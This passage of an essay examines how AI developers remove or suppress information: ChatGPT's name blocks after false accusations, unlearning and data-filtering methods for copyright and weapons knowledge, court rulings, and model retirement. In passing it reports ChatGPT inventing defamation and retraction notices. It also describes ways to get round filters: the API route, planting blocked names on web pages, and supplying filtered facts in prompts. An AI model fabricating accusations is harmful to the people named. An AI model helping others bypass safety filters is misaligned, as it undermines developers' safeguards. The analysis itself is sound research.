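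Journalists pieced together possible reasons, and the evidence is best for Hood's case. He had worked for Note Printing Australia, a company connected with the country's central bank, and ChatGPT falsely stated that he was among those found guilty in a bribery case there. His lawyers said he had exposed the bribes and was never charged, Fortune (2023) reported. He threatened to sue. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI ended the dispute in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and that Ars Technica journalists came across the block on his name a few months later.

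Turley had a similar grievance but took no legal action. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had sexually harassed someone on a trip to Alaska with students while teaching at Georgetown University. The trip never took place, he had never taught at Georgetown, and the newspaper article ChatGPT cited did not exist. Turley writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) that the block lasted more than a year and that OpenAI never contacted him.

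Scorza had posted advice on using the GDPR to have ChatGPT delete a person's data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI answered his request by blocking his name. If so, OpenAI met an erasure request with suppression, but it has not confirmed this. Techdirt could find no reason for the block on Faber's name. Zittrain has written about the right to be forgotten, but he told journalists that he had not asked for his name to be blocked and did not know why it was.

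The common theory that OpenAI blocked people who complained or sued therefore does not fit every case. It also does not explain why ChatGPT would still discuss Mark Walters, a radio host who sued the company for defamation. Techdirt accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. Ars Technica's reporter replied that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood, and that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed them. The timing makes Hood's case a plausible origin for the filter, but OpenAI's silence does not confirm the theory for the other names.

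Some people asked ChatGPT why it refused to say certain things. It gave The Independent a list of possible causes, including privacy concerns and incomplete data (*ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*). A model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the list is not evidence of what OpenAI did.

### People who share a name

The filter matched a string of letters, so it affected everyone with that name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that companies need a way to distinguish between people who share a name.

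Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the tool had flagged. Many people suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, who said he had made no request. Others pointed to a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. In his last years, banks froze his transactions, his travel plans fell through, and some of his academic correspondence never arrived, because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not tell The New York Times whether the block was related to his case.

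After OpenAI lifted that block, ChatGPT could identify the professor as an academic, but it produced nothing about the watch list, although several newspapers had covered the story. This may have been an ordinary gap in what the model had learned, but a reader could not tell it from a deliberate omission.

The treasurer's name could cause the same difficulty. If the name is common, a filter would also block answers about a local doctor or a footballer who shares it. Adding the town and the office to the rule would prevent this, but a neighbour could then get past the filter by leaving those details out.

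### What the block did to accounts of events

A filter on a name also disrupts answers to questions that don't mention it. In an essay quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard research centre he directs, Zittrain wrote that ChatGPT broke down when his name was the answer to a question. A student who asked who had exposed the bribery at Note Printing Australia would presumably have got the same error message. The block that stopped ChatGPT from falsely saying Hood had been convicted would then also have stopped it from saying that he exposed the bribery.

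Turley had argued before Congress against impeaching Donald Trump. An opinion piece in The Highland County Press complained that students who used ChatGPT to learn about the impeachment would not find his testimony, and called this censorship. The complaint about the missing testimony is fair, but "censorship" is a strong word for a fault in one product when newspapers and the congressional record stayed available.

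Blocking also let third parties interfere. Ars Technica noted that a website could add a blocked name to its pages to keep ChatGPT from reading them. This would also block everything else on those pages, including material about people who had never asked for their names to be blocked.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT still gave no answer about Turley. It is unclear whether any of the five remaining blocks was still in place in 2026. OpenAI never published a list of blocked names, so users could discover each block only when ChatGPT failed to answer.

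Turley asks whether people should have not only a right to be forgotten but also a right to be known, which he concedes has no precedent in American law. His own complaint is easier to accept than such a general right, because he objected to a false story and the remedy removed true information about him as well.

### Failing the person and the reader at once

An imperfect removal can leave both the person and the public worse off than a good removal or none. It is not always a compromise in which the person gets some privacy and the public keeps some information.

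The name block, a form of suppression, stopped the consumer app from repeating the false stories about Hood and Turley, but it could not stop other products built on the same models. When the false story about Turley first appeared, Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated it. The block also prevented the app's users from getting accurate information about both men. Such a block would hardly meet CNIL's condition that nobody can circumvent the filter, because software developers could avoid it by using the other interface.

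Incomplete unlearning can similarly mislead casual users while leaving the information available to determined ones. Suppose the developer uses gradient ascent on the treasurer's three newspaper pages, but the weights still hold information about the conviction. A resident who asks one plain question may be told, falsely, that the treasurer retired. Someone who already suspects a scandal and wants to embarrass the treasurer will try several approaches and may get the true answer, so the unlearning may fail against the person the treasurer had most reason to fear.

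Weak methods can still be useful. Most neighbours will ask one plain question, and a dependable refusal would handle it without telling anyone anything false, as long as the developer doesn't tell the treasurer that the conviction is gone from the model.

A method that fails only against persistent attempts is not enough to protect the home address of someone hiding from a violent former partner, because that person has to worry about the most determined searcher. Historians would lose almost nothing if the address disappeared entirely. The developer therefore has good reason to delete documents containing the address from the training data, filter the current product's output and make sure that the next model is not trained on those documents.

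In either case, the developer needs to repeat its tests whenever it trains the model further or compresses it, so it has to keep a note of what it removed. The treasurer may find this uncomfortable, since the company must keep a record of the conviction to check that its model no longer reveals it. But the note would also be a model's closest equivalent to the slip of paper that an archivist leaves in place of a closed file.

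## Requests to remove copyrighted works and hazardous facts

The newspaper that reported the treasurer's conviction in 1996 may also write to the developer. It objects to the chatbot reciting its article to readers who would otherwise pay for it, but not to the chatbot telling people about the fraud. Governments worried about terrorism want instructions for making weapons removed from models, but they seldom want to hide the fact that somebody once made such weapons. These requests seem easier to reconcile with the historical record than the treasurer's, because the people making them don't object to the history itself.

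### Removing the wording and keeping the event

Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, but anyone may repeat the facts themselves. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the US Supreme Court wrote that no author may copyright "the facts he narrates". The Nation, a magazine, had printed passages about the pardon of Richard Nixon from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. It lost because it had copied at least 300 of Ford's words, but anyone could still report the reasons he gave for the pardon.

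The newspaper can therefore ask the developer to stop the model from reproducing its wording, but copyright gives it no claim over the date of the trial or the length of the sentence. The law calls for the easier technical task. In the DUSK test described earlier, most unlearning methods could remove a document's wording but had trouble removing its facts.

A developer can still remove too much. *OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of removing the Harry Potter novels from a model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to four-option questions about the novels and on MMLU, the broad exam. Guessing would score about 25% on either. The last column adds up the probabilities the model gives to the actual next words of a passage, so a high number means it predicts the text well.

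| Method | Harry Potter questions | General exam | Prediction of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 37.6 | 46.4 | 2,560 |
| Generic continuations (the 2023 experiment) | 33.9 | 43.1 | 2,161 |
| NPO | 30.7 | 44.9 | 2,287 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.4 | 26.9 | almost 0 |
| OBLIVIATE | 25.8 | 45.6 | 7 |

Gradient ascent removed the novels, along with nearly everything else the model knew. NPO preserved the model's general knowledge but left most of its ability to predict the novels' text, which is what a copyright holder would care about. OBLIVIATE did well on all three measures. It has another AI model pick out words to suppress, trains the target model to give those words a probability of zero, and uses similar documents and encyclopaedia text to preserve the model's other knowledge.

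The procedure picks out words that include the names of people, places and events. That suits a novel, because copyright covers facts an author has made up, as an American appeals court held in 1998 in a case about a *Seinfeld* quiz book. In the newspaper's article, however, those words would include the treasurer's name and the town, which copyright does not protect. A developer that used the same procedure for news reports would delete historical facts to protect the wording of the articles.

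Wording and fact are harder to separate when historians need the exact words. In 1987 another American appeals court stopped a biography of J.D. Salinger that quoted and closely paraphrased his unpublished letters. The biographer could still report the facts in them, but much of the value of a letter or diary is in its wording. A paraphrase of a survivor's testimony may lose the difference between "I saw" and "they told us", which can matter a great deal.

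Unlike a text, a photograph cannot be reworded to keep its facts and remove its copyrighted expression. Time Inc. owned the copyright in Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination and sued over a book that contained sketches copied from its frames. In 1968 a judge allowed the book under fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, because of the public interest in the murder. The law's separation of fact from expression would not have been enough to permit the sketches.

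A copyrighted work can itself be a historical event. An account of Martin Luther King's speech at the March on Washington that left out his words would omit much of what happened there. His estate sued CBS for using the speech in a documentary, and in 1999 an appeals court held that King had not lost his copyright by delivering it to a crowd. Governments can also hold copyright in records of what they did. Germany refused on security grounds to release army reports on Afghanistan, then sued a newspaper publisher for putting leaked copies online. Its Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in 2020 because the publisher was reporting current events.

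Losing a model's ability to recite copyrighted works matters less than it may seem, because its quotations were never good evidence of what anyone wrote, and a nearly correct quotation can do more harm than none. A chatbot that describes a letter and links to the archive is more useful to a biographer than one that quotes it from memory. But a filter that blocks a passage usually blocks it for everyone, including people the law would allow to quote it under exceptions such as fair use, which depend on why someone is copying.

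### What courts have required of developers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Three authors sued in 2024. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train on books they have bought, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated ones.

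The parties in *Bartz v. Anthropic* then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, the Associated Press reported. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists 482,460 works. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* explains that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to keep them.

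The settlement does not require Anthropic to change its models. The company stated that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on any part of the two collections. One objector wanted the court to have AI models deleted, and another wanted Claude to cite sources in its answers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California replied that such requests went beyond the settlement. The request for sources deserved more attention from anyone concerned with history, because it would have added some of the attribution that models lack. Authors keep their claims about what Anthropic's models produce and about anything the company does from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed.

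Historians should lose very little if these files are destroyed. The files are copies of books, most of which publishers and libraries still have, and Anthropic was very unlikely to let scholars use them.

A German court has gone further and issued an order about the model itself. Lawyers for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. They used plain questions, such as what the chorus was, with web search turned off. ChatGPT produced the lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with changes.

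On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that a model which has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, even if nobody can point to a separate file. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer to find patterns). Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception to preparing the training documents but not to the copy that stays in the model. The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages and disclose its revenue from the lyrics. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), also requires OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and its chatbot's answers, or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI has appealed.

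A filter could satisfy the part of the order about answers but not the part about models. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised that removing data from a trained model is hard but left the developer to solve the problem. The law firm suggests filters, licences or a different approach to training future versions. Ordinary product changes may also help a developer comply. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4, one of the two models in the case, from ChatGPT in Germany six months before the judgment.

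GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the real songwriters. The court dismissed that part of the claim. For the historical record, it was the more serious complaint, because altered lyrics, unlike exact copies, can mislead people about who wrote what.

The same court ruled against Suno, which runs an AI music generator, on 31 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the reasoning as a distinction between taking information from a work, which the mining exception allows, and retaining the work itself. This resembles copyright law's old separation of fact from expression, applied to model weights. If higher courts agree, a model in Germany could lawfully retain the fact of the treasurer's conviction but not the newspaper's paragraphs about it. The ruling is not final. Suno had argued that GEMA,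 which entered the same prompts up to 176 times, got its results by narrowing its prompts.

Britain's High Court took a different view of the weights in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that a model is not an "infringing copy", because its weights do not contain or reproduce the works, The Decoder reports. On that reasoning, a British developer would have no copy in the weights to remove.

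Copyright orders like the Munich one will mostly concern famous texts, because models tend to memorise passages that occur many times in their training data, such as hit songs. These texts survive in so many other places that they will not be lost. A model is much less likely to have memorised a single local report from 1996. Erasure requests carry almost the opposite risk, because they most easily remove facts that few people wrote down.

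None of these rulings led to a model being destroyed, but destruction is an available remedy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition algorithms built from its users' pictures, and the New York Times asked for destruction when it sued OpenAI in 2023. A court would need a strong reason to order that remedy for a large language model instead of damages.

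A dispute about retrieval may affect readers more than any of the rulings on weights. *Like Company v. Google* is a Hungarian case now before the EU Court of Justice. According to Digital Policy Alert, an Advocate General advised in autumn 2026 that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it fetches and reuses press articles in real time. Publishers have a fair complaint if the chatbot's summary replaces a visit to their site. But if the chatbot loses access to the articles, it may still answer from its weights, and readers would get the same history without a link or a date. A licence would avoid that, at least for publishers large enough to negotiate one.

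### An order to keep what users had deleted

The New York Times case also involved a conflict between users' requests to delete their chats and the court's need for evidence. The publishers had to prove what ChatGPT had told its users, but OpenAI normally deleted chats within 30 days of a user's request. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be among the most likely to delete their chats.

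On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output it would otherwise delete, even when users had asked for the deletion or privacy laws required it. The order covered most consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

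The argument for the order is that a saved chat, unlike the weights, is a record that can prove what the product told someone. If OpenAI had deleted the chats, nobody could have reconstructed them. Article 17 of the GDPR similarly exempts data needed for legal claims from erasure.

The order was still very broad. Most of the people whose chats OpenAI kept had never asked ChatGPT for a newspaper article, and some had deleted conversations about their health or their marriages. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, which suggests a sample might have been enough from the start. Under the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic must likewise keep even a pirated book while a court needs it as evidence.

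### Blocking AI companies and losing the archive

Some publishers try to keep their articles from AI companies without waiting for a court to act, and in doing so they also block the Internet Archive, the nonprofit library that runs the Wayback Machine. The Wayback Machine holds more than a trillion saved web pages. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, points out that these copies are often the only reliable evidence of how a news story first appeared, because publishers edit and remove articles.

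Publishers fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the Archive's copies. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs and licensing, called the Archive a good citizen and described the problem as one of unintended consequences, according to Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026).

A website can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a public file called robots.txt. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, checked these files for names associated with the Archive's crawlers. By May 2026 they had found 382 news sites that disallowed at least one, compared with 241 in January. Of these sites, 342 were local outlets, and 93% were in the United States. Many belong to large chains such as USA Today Co., McClatchy and Tribune Publishing.

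heise online's *Fighting AI training* puts the rise at more than half in five months, but part of it reflects a wider search. In May the researchers looked for additional crawler names and checked sites outside their original database. Some publishers also block names that the Archive says it does not use, which may have no effect. On the other hand, a robots.txt file is only a request, and EFF reports that The New York Times has added technical barriers that go beyond it.

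The publishers' fear has some basis. In 2023 The Washington Post found pages from the Wayback Machine in C4, a collection of web text that Google had used to train models. But no publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Archive, which limits bulk downloading and permits only research use. The Internet Archive quotes Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who argues that blocking the Archive won't stop AI training and will make parts of the journalistic record disappear.

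Masnick's second point is stronger. Removing an article from a model doesn't delete the original, but if nobody saves a copy and the newspaper closes, the article may be lost. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few local papers, told publishers in a petition that the work depends on archived stories from outlets that no longer exist. The treasurer's town may be in the same position. The three local website pages that reported a conviction could disappear because the paper's owner tried to keep them out of a chatbot.

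When material is too sensitive or valuable to open at once, archivists can take the milder step of keeping it but closing it to readers for a time. The Archive could save the pages now and release them after the publisher's commercial interest has faded. Publishers would have to trust the Archive's security, but future readers would still be able to read the newspaper.

### Testing whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge

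Developers remove hazardous facts to keep people from using them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Li, Pan and colleagues, provides a common way to measure success. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

The questions are a proxy because a public test about actual weapons recipes would be hazardous. The specialists who wrote them asked about knowledge that precedes or is closely related to making a weapon, and left out the most sensitive material. A model that does badly on the questions probably can't help much with a weapon, though doing well doesn't prove that it can.

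Li and colleagues also tested RMU, a method that disturbs a model's internal representations of hazardous text. On a model with seven billion weights, it lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the computer security score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Random guessing would score 25%. The score on the general exam fell by only one point. In OBLIVIATE's tests on another model, RMU was less effective, lowering the biology score from 71.2% to 49.4%.

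The general exam score fell by only one point overall, but the loss in some ordinary science subjects was larger. Scores fell most in virology and computer security, where the questions cover introductory knowledge that a nurse or a network administrator might need. They fell much less in college biology and computer science. This agrees with the RippleBench result described earlier, in which removing hazardous biology did the most damage to the topics closest to it.

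### Leaving hazardous documents out of training

A developer that knows in advance what a model should not learn can filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents about biological threats. They used a quick search to find documents containing suspicious terms, then a small language model to select which of those to leave out. The filtering used less than one per cent of the computing power needed for training.

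The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted learning the missing material when trained further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models whose developers had added protections after training. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since their developers cannot control later training.

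When the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could work with it. An attacker who has the right paper, or a chatbot that can search for it, could therefore get around the filtering. The same ability means that a filtered model can still help a historian read a file from a weapons archive.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a smaller effect in Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell by about a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model's performance on ordinary tasks did not fall significantly.

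Both experiments discarded text in large pieces. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that a developer can be more precise. They tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving their knowledge of biology. Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents reduced medical knowledge by the same amount and biology knowledge by less. The method also worked better on larger models. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model on medical text with only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The choice of unit could matter greatly for history, because a long account of a weapons programme may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole account.

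Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, has now tried filtering on a subject with many legitimate uses. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and anyone can now train the model further.

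Kimi's score probably remained high because of the limits of removal. Bogen and colleagues point out that deleting documents can't target a general ability such as synthesising a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from many harmless sources. Attacking a program uses much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing one, so Moonshot might have had to make the model a worse programmer to lower the score much further.

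### Keeping the history of an attack

In principle, a model can contain information about who carried out an attack and why it failed without containing the information needed to repeat it. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Two years earlier, it had sprayed anthrax from a rooftop in the city, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. A reader can learn about the attacks, the trials and the warnings that the police missed without instructions for making either weapon.

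The reasons an attack failed are the hardest information to classify as historical or hazardous. Investigators later found that Aum's anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not cause disease in the way the cult had hoped. This fact explains the outcome and appears in any general history of the case. A detailed account of the cult's laboratory failures would also interest historians of terrorism, but it could serve as a list of mistakes to avoid. A filter could reasonably keep the explanation and remove the detailed account, but only if it were designed to distinguish between them.

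Sometimes the technical detail is the evidence that an event happened. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and that animals had died farther along the same line. The paper discusses how anthrax spreads through the air, so a filter for biological threats might well discard it. The official story about the meat contains much less science, so it could still remain in a model's training data.

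Nobody knows how often filters do this, because the usual tests can't detect it. MMLU has questions on 57 subjects, including school history, and a model could lose everything about Sverdlovsk without noticeably changing its average score. Moonshot's hacking score likewise can't show whether Kimi can still answer questions about who attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges with the Stuxnet program and how researchers traced it. A better test would cover the date, people responsible, outcome and evidence for each of several dozen weapons programmes and attacks, alongside the technical questions that the model is supposed to fail. Such a test would cost little compared with training a model, and developers who use filters should run it.

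### The hydrogen bomb article and the bird flu papers

Governments tried to separate the working details from the rest of a text long before AI. In 1979 The Progressive, a small American political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no access to classified documents, had put the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy was preventing a proper debate on nuclear policy.

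The government offered to help rewrite the article without the technical passages. The magazine refused, and the government went to court. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb unaided, but thought it might help another country build one sooner. He saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear weapons, and in March 1979 he issued an injunction against publication. In September a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same design. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November.

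Warren's distinction between the debate and the design is reasonable and supports filtering. The injunction had to keep the design from everyone, so one newspaper was enough to defeat it. A developer that filters a model is only trying to avoid giving every user expert help on the subject for as long as they want it. It can do this while Morland's article remains in libraries, where historians can still read it. But Morland was right that the passages the government wanted removed were his proof that the secret was no longer secret. Without them, readers would have had to take his word for it.

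The dispute over bird flu research was closer to what developers now attempt. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Readers would still have learned the finding that mattered for public policy, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals.

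Other scientists objected that health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, and that nobody can check a result without the methods. The board had hoped that the full papers could go to people with a good reason to see them, but governments and journals could not agree on how to arrange this. In March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers, the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months.

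Selective access is easier to arrange for a model than it was for a journal. A developer can release a filtered version to the public and let a vetted laboratory use a version trained on the omitted papers, or let the laboratory's scientists supply those papers in the prompt. Historians of weapons programmes would also need access, and a system designed by biosecurity officials could easily exclude them.

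## What researchers lose when a model is changed

Other researchers besides historians of weapons programmes have reason to want an unaltered model. Suppose the developer grants the treasurer's request in March, changes the model and keeps its old name. A political scientist who ran an experiment on the model in January can no longer repeat it. A historian who studies the model for traces of what people had written online by 2026 is now studying a version that the developer has since altered. A student who asks it about corruption in small towns gets a shorter answer, with no sign that it used to be longer.

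### Repeating an experiment

Researchers test a published result by repeating the experiment, which for a language model means asking the same model the same questions. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about the same as random guessing. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that nobody can assume a new version will behave much like the old one.

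The two versions had dates in their names, so a careful researcher could tell them apart. Someone who asked only for "gpt-4" got whichever version was the default that day, and could have mistaken the effect of a version change for a discovery. Nobody can now repeat the comparison through OpenAI's ordinary service. OpenAI set the March version's shutdown for 26 March 2026 (*Deprecations*) and the June version's for 23 October (*Deprecation notice*).

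Some changes come with no new name at all. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted models from ten companies for more than four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the likeliest first tokens of a reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24:

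S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and far outside the model's usual fluctuations. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token has become nearly three times more or less likely. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 models. Anyone can download an open-weight model in a fixed form, but a hosting company may run it differently from one week to the next. When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

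The method can't distinguish new weights from new software or new chips, so some of the 37 may have had nothing to do with the model itself. But in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training, so it might well detect the treasurer's removal too. It did much worse when the training changed only a small set of added weights, as the lighter form of NPO does. Even after a successful detection, the political scientist would know only that something had changed, not that a conviction was missing.

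Ordinary model retirement probably disrupts far more research than erasure requests do. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) searched 74,029 papers on language technology and found 20,575 that used a closed model (one whose weights the company doesn't release) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those papers relied on at least one version whose retirement the company had announced, and 34.3% on at least one that had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these companies had been shut down.

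Medicine has the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of the cases where a paper named a model, the company had retired the model before publication or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

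Researchers can notice a model's retirement more easily than a small removal. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, whereas a model altered under its old name keeps responding. The removal can therefore matter, even though a developer could fairly object that the whole model will disappear in a year or two.

Researchers also cause much of the difficulty in reproducing results. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI's models. Thirteen had code or data too incomplete to use, so keeping the models unchanged would not have made those studies reproducible. The other five ran, but only two partly reproduced the published results, and none did so fully.

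### The model as evidence of its time

A model is good evidence of what people who asked a chatbot in 2026 were likely to be told, though it is not a record of the events it describes. A historian in 2060 could ask the old models, in Russian and in English, the question about the invention of radio and get roughly the answers that users got. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists the loss of comparisons between past and present models among the downsides of retiring models. Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, accept that companies have good reasons to restrict outdated models, but want companies to do so in ways that let research across versions continue.

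Old models can also matter to the people they harmed. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint concerns a false accusation that ChatGPT stopped repeating, perhaps only because it had begun to search the web. An investigator would need the old weights to find out whether they would still produce the accusation.

A model is much weaker evidence of its training data than the training documents themselves, but developers rarely publish those documents. If an altered model produces nothing about the treasurer, the web may have contained nothing, the model may have failed to learn what was there, or the developer may have removed it. An unaltered model would rule out only the last explanation.

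The altered model is as authentic as the original to a historian studying what the public was told, because it is the version people used after March. That historian needs both versions and the date of the change.

### How journals mark a paper they no longer trust

Scientific journals have long been able to withdraw a claim without hiding that somebody made it. When a journal retracts a paper, usually because of fraud or serious error, it tells readers not to rely on it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines most large publishers follow, asks journals to leave the paper online, mark it clearly and link it to a notice that gives the reason. In rare cases, such as defamation, a breach of privacy or a serious danger to health, a journal may take down the text. Even then, it keeps the title and the authors' names online and explains why it removed the text.

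Researchers still use papers retracted for fraud. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) began with 16,663 retraction notices and identified 1,540 such papers. It then compared the full texts of 800 of them with 800 genuine papers from the same journals and years to see how fraudulent authors write. Deleting the fraudulent papers would have made this comparison impossible.

Language models often reproduce a paper's content without the notice that it was retracted. In 2025 Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess, 30 times each, the quality of 217 articles that had been retracted or seriously criticized. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retractions or criticism, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions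 and errors* adds that 190 of the articles received relatively high scores.

Nobody had asked ChatGPT about retractions in that test, so Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models directly. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The best model identified 29 of them and the worst 19. He had told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied only that the text gave no sign of a retraction, so they might have identified more retractions with a different prompt.

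The explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right. One model gave fabricated data as the reason for the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper, but the reason in the journal's notice was that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. That difference could matter a great deal to the people who wrote the paper. False alarms about sound papers were rare, at 55 in about 49,000 usable answers on full texts, but some came with invented retraction notices. One of these notices contained a plagiarism charge against a genuine paper, a list of the works the paper had supposedly copied and an editor's signature.

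Products that can search for papers did better but were still unreliable. Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in the summer of 2025 on 15 retracted papers, with five questions about each. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools sold specifically for research did not do so for any paper, and one of them, SciSpace, included the retracted paper without a warning in its overview of eight of the 15 topics. The scoring was strict, as calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong, but a doctor needs to know whether a paper is retracted or only controversial. Newer models may do better.

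Such results give some support to making models forget retracted papers. A model that has learned both the paper and the notice may repeat the finding without the warning, which is dangerous if the finding concerns a drug. But forgetting the paper would not reliably remove the finding, because later papers and news reports repeat it. The model would also be unable to help a student who has found the paper and asks about it. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and retracted it in 2010. A model that had forgotten the paper would struggle to explain why vaccination rates fell in Britain.

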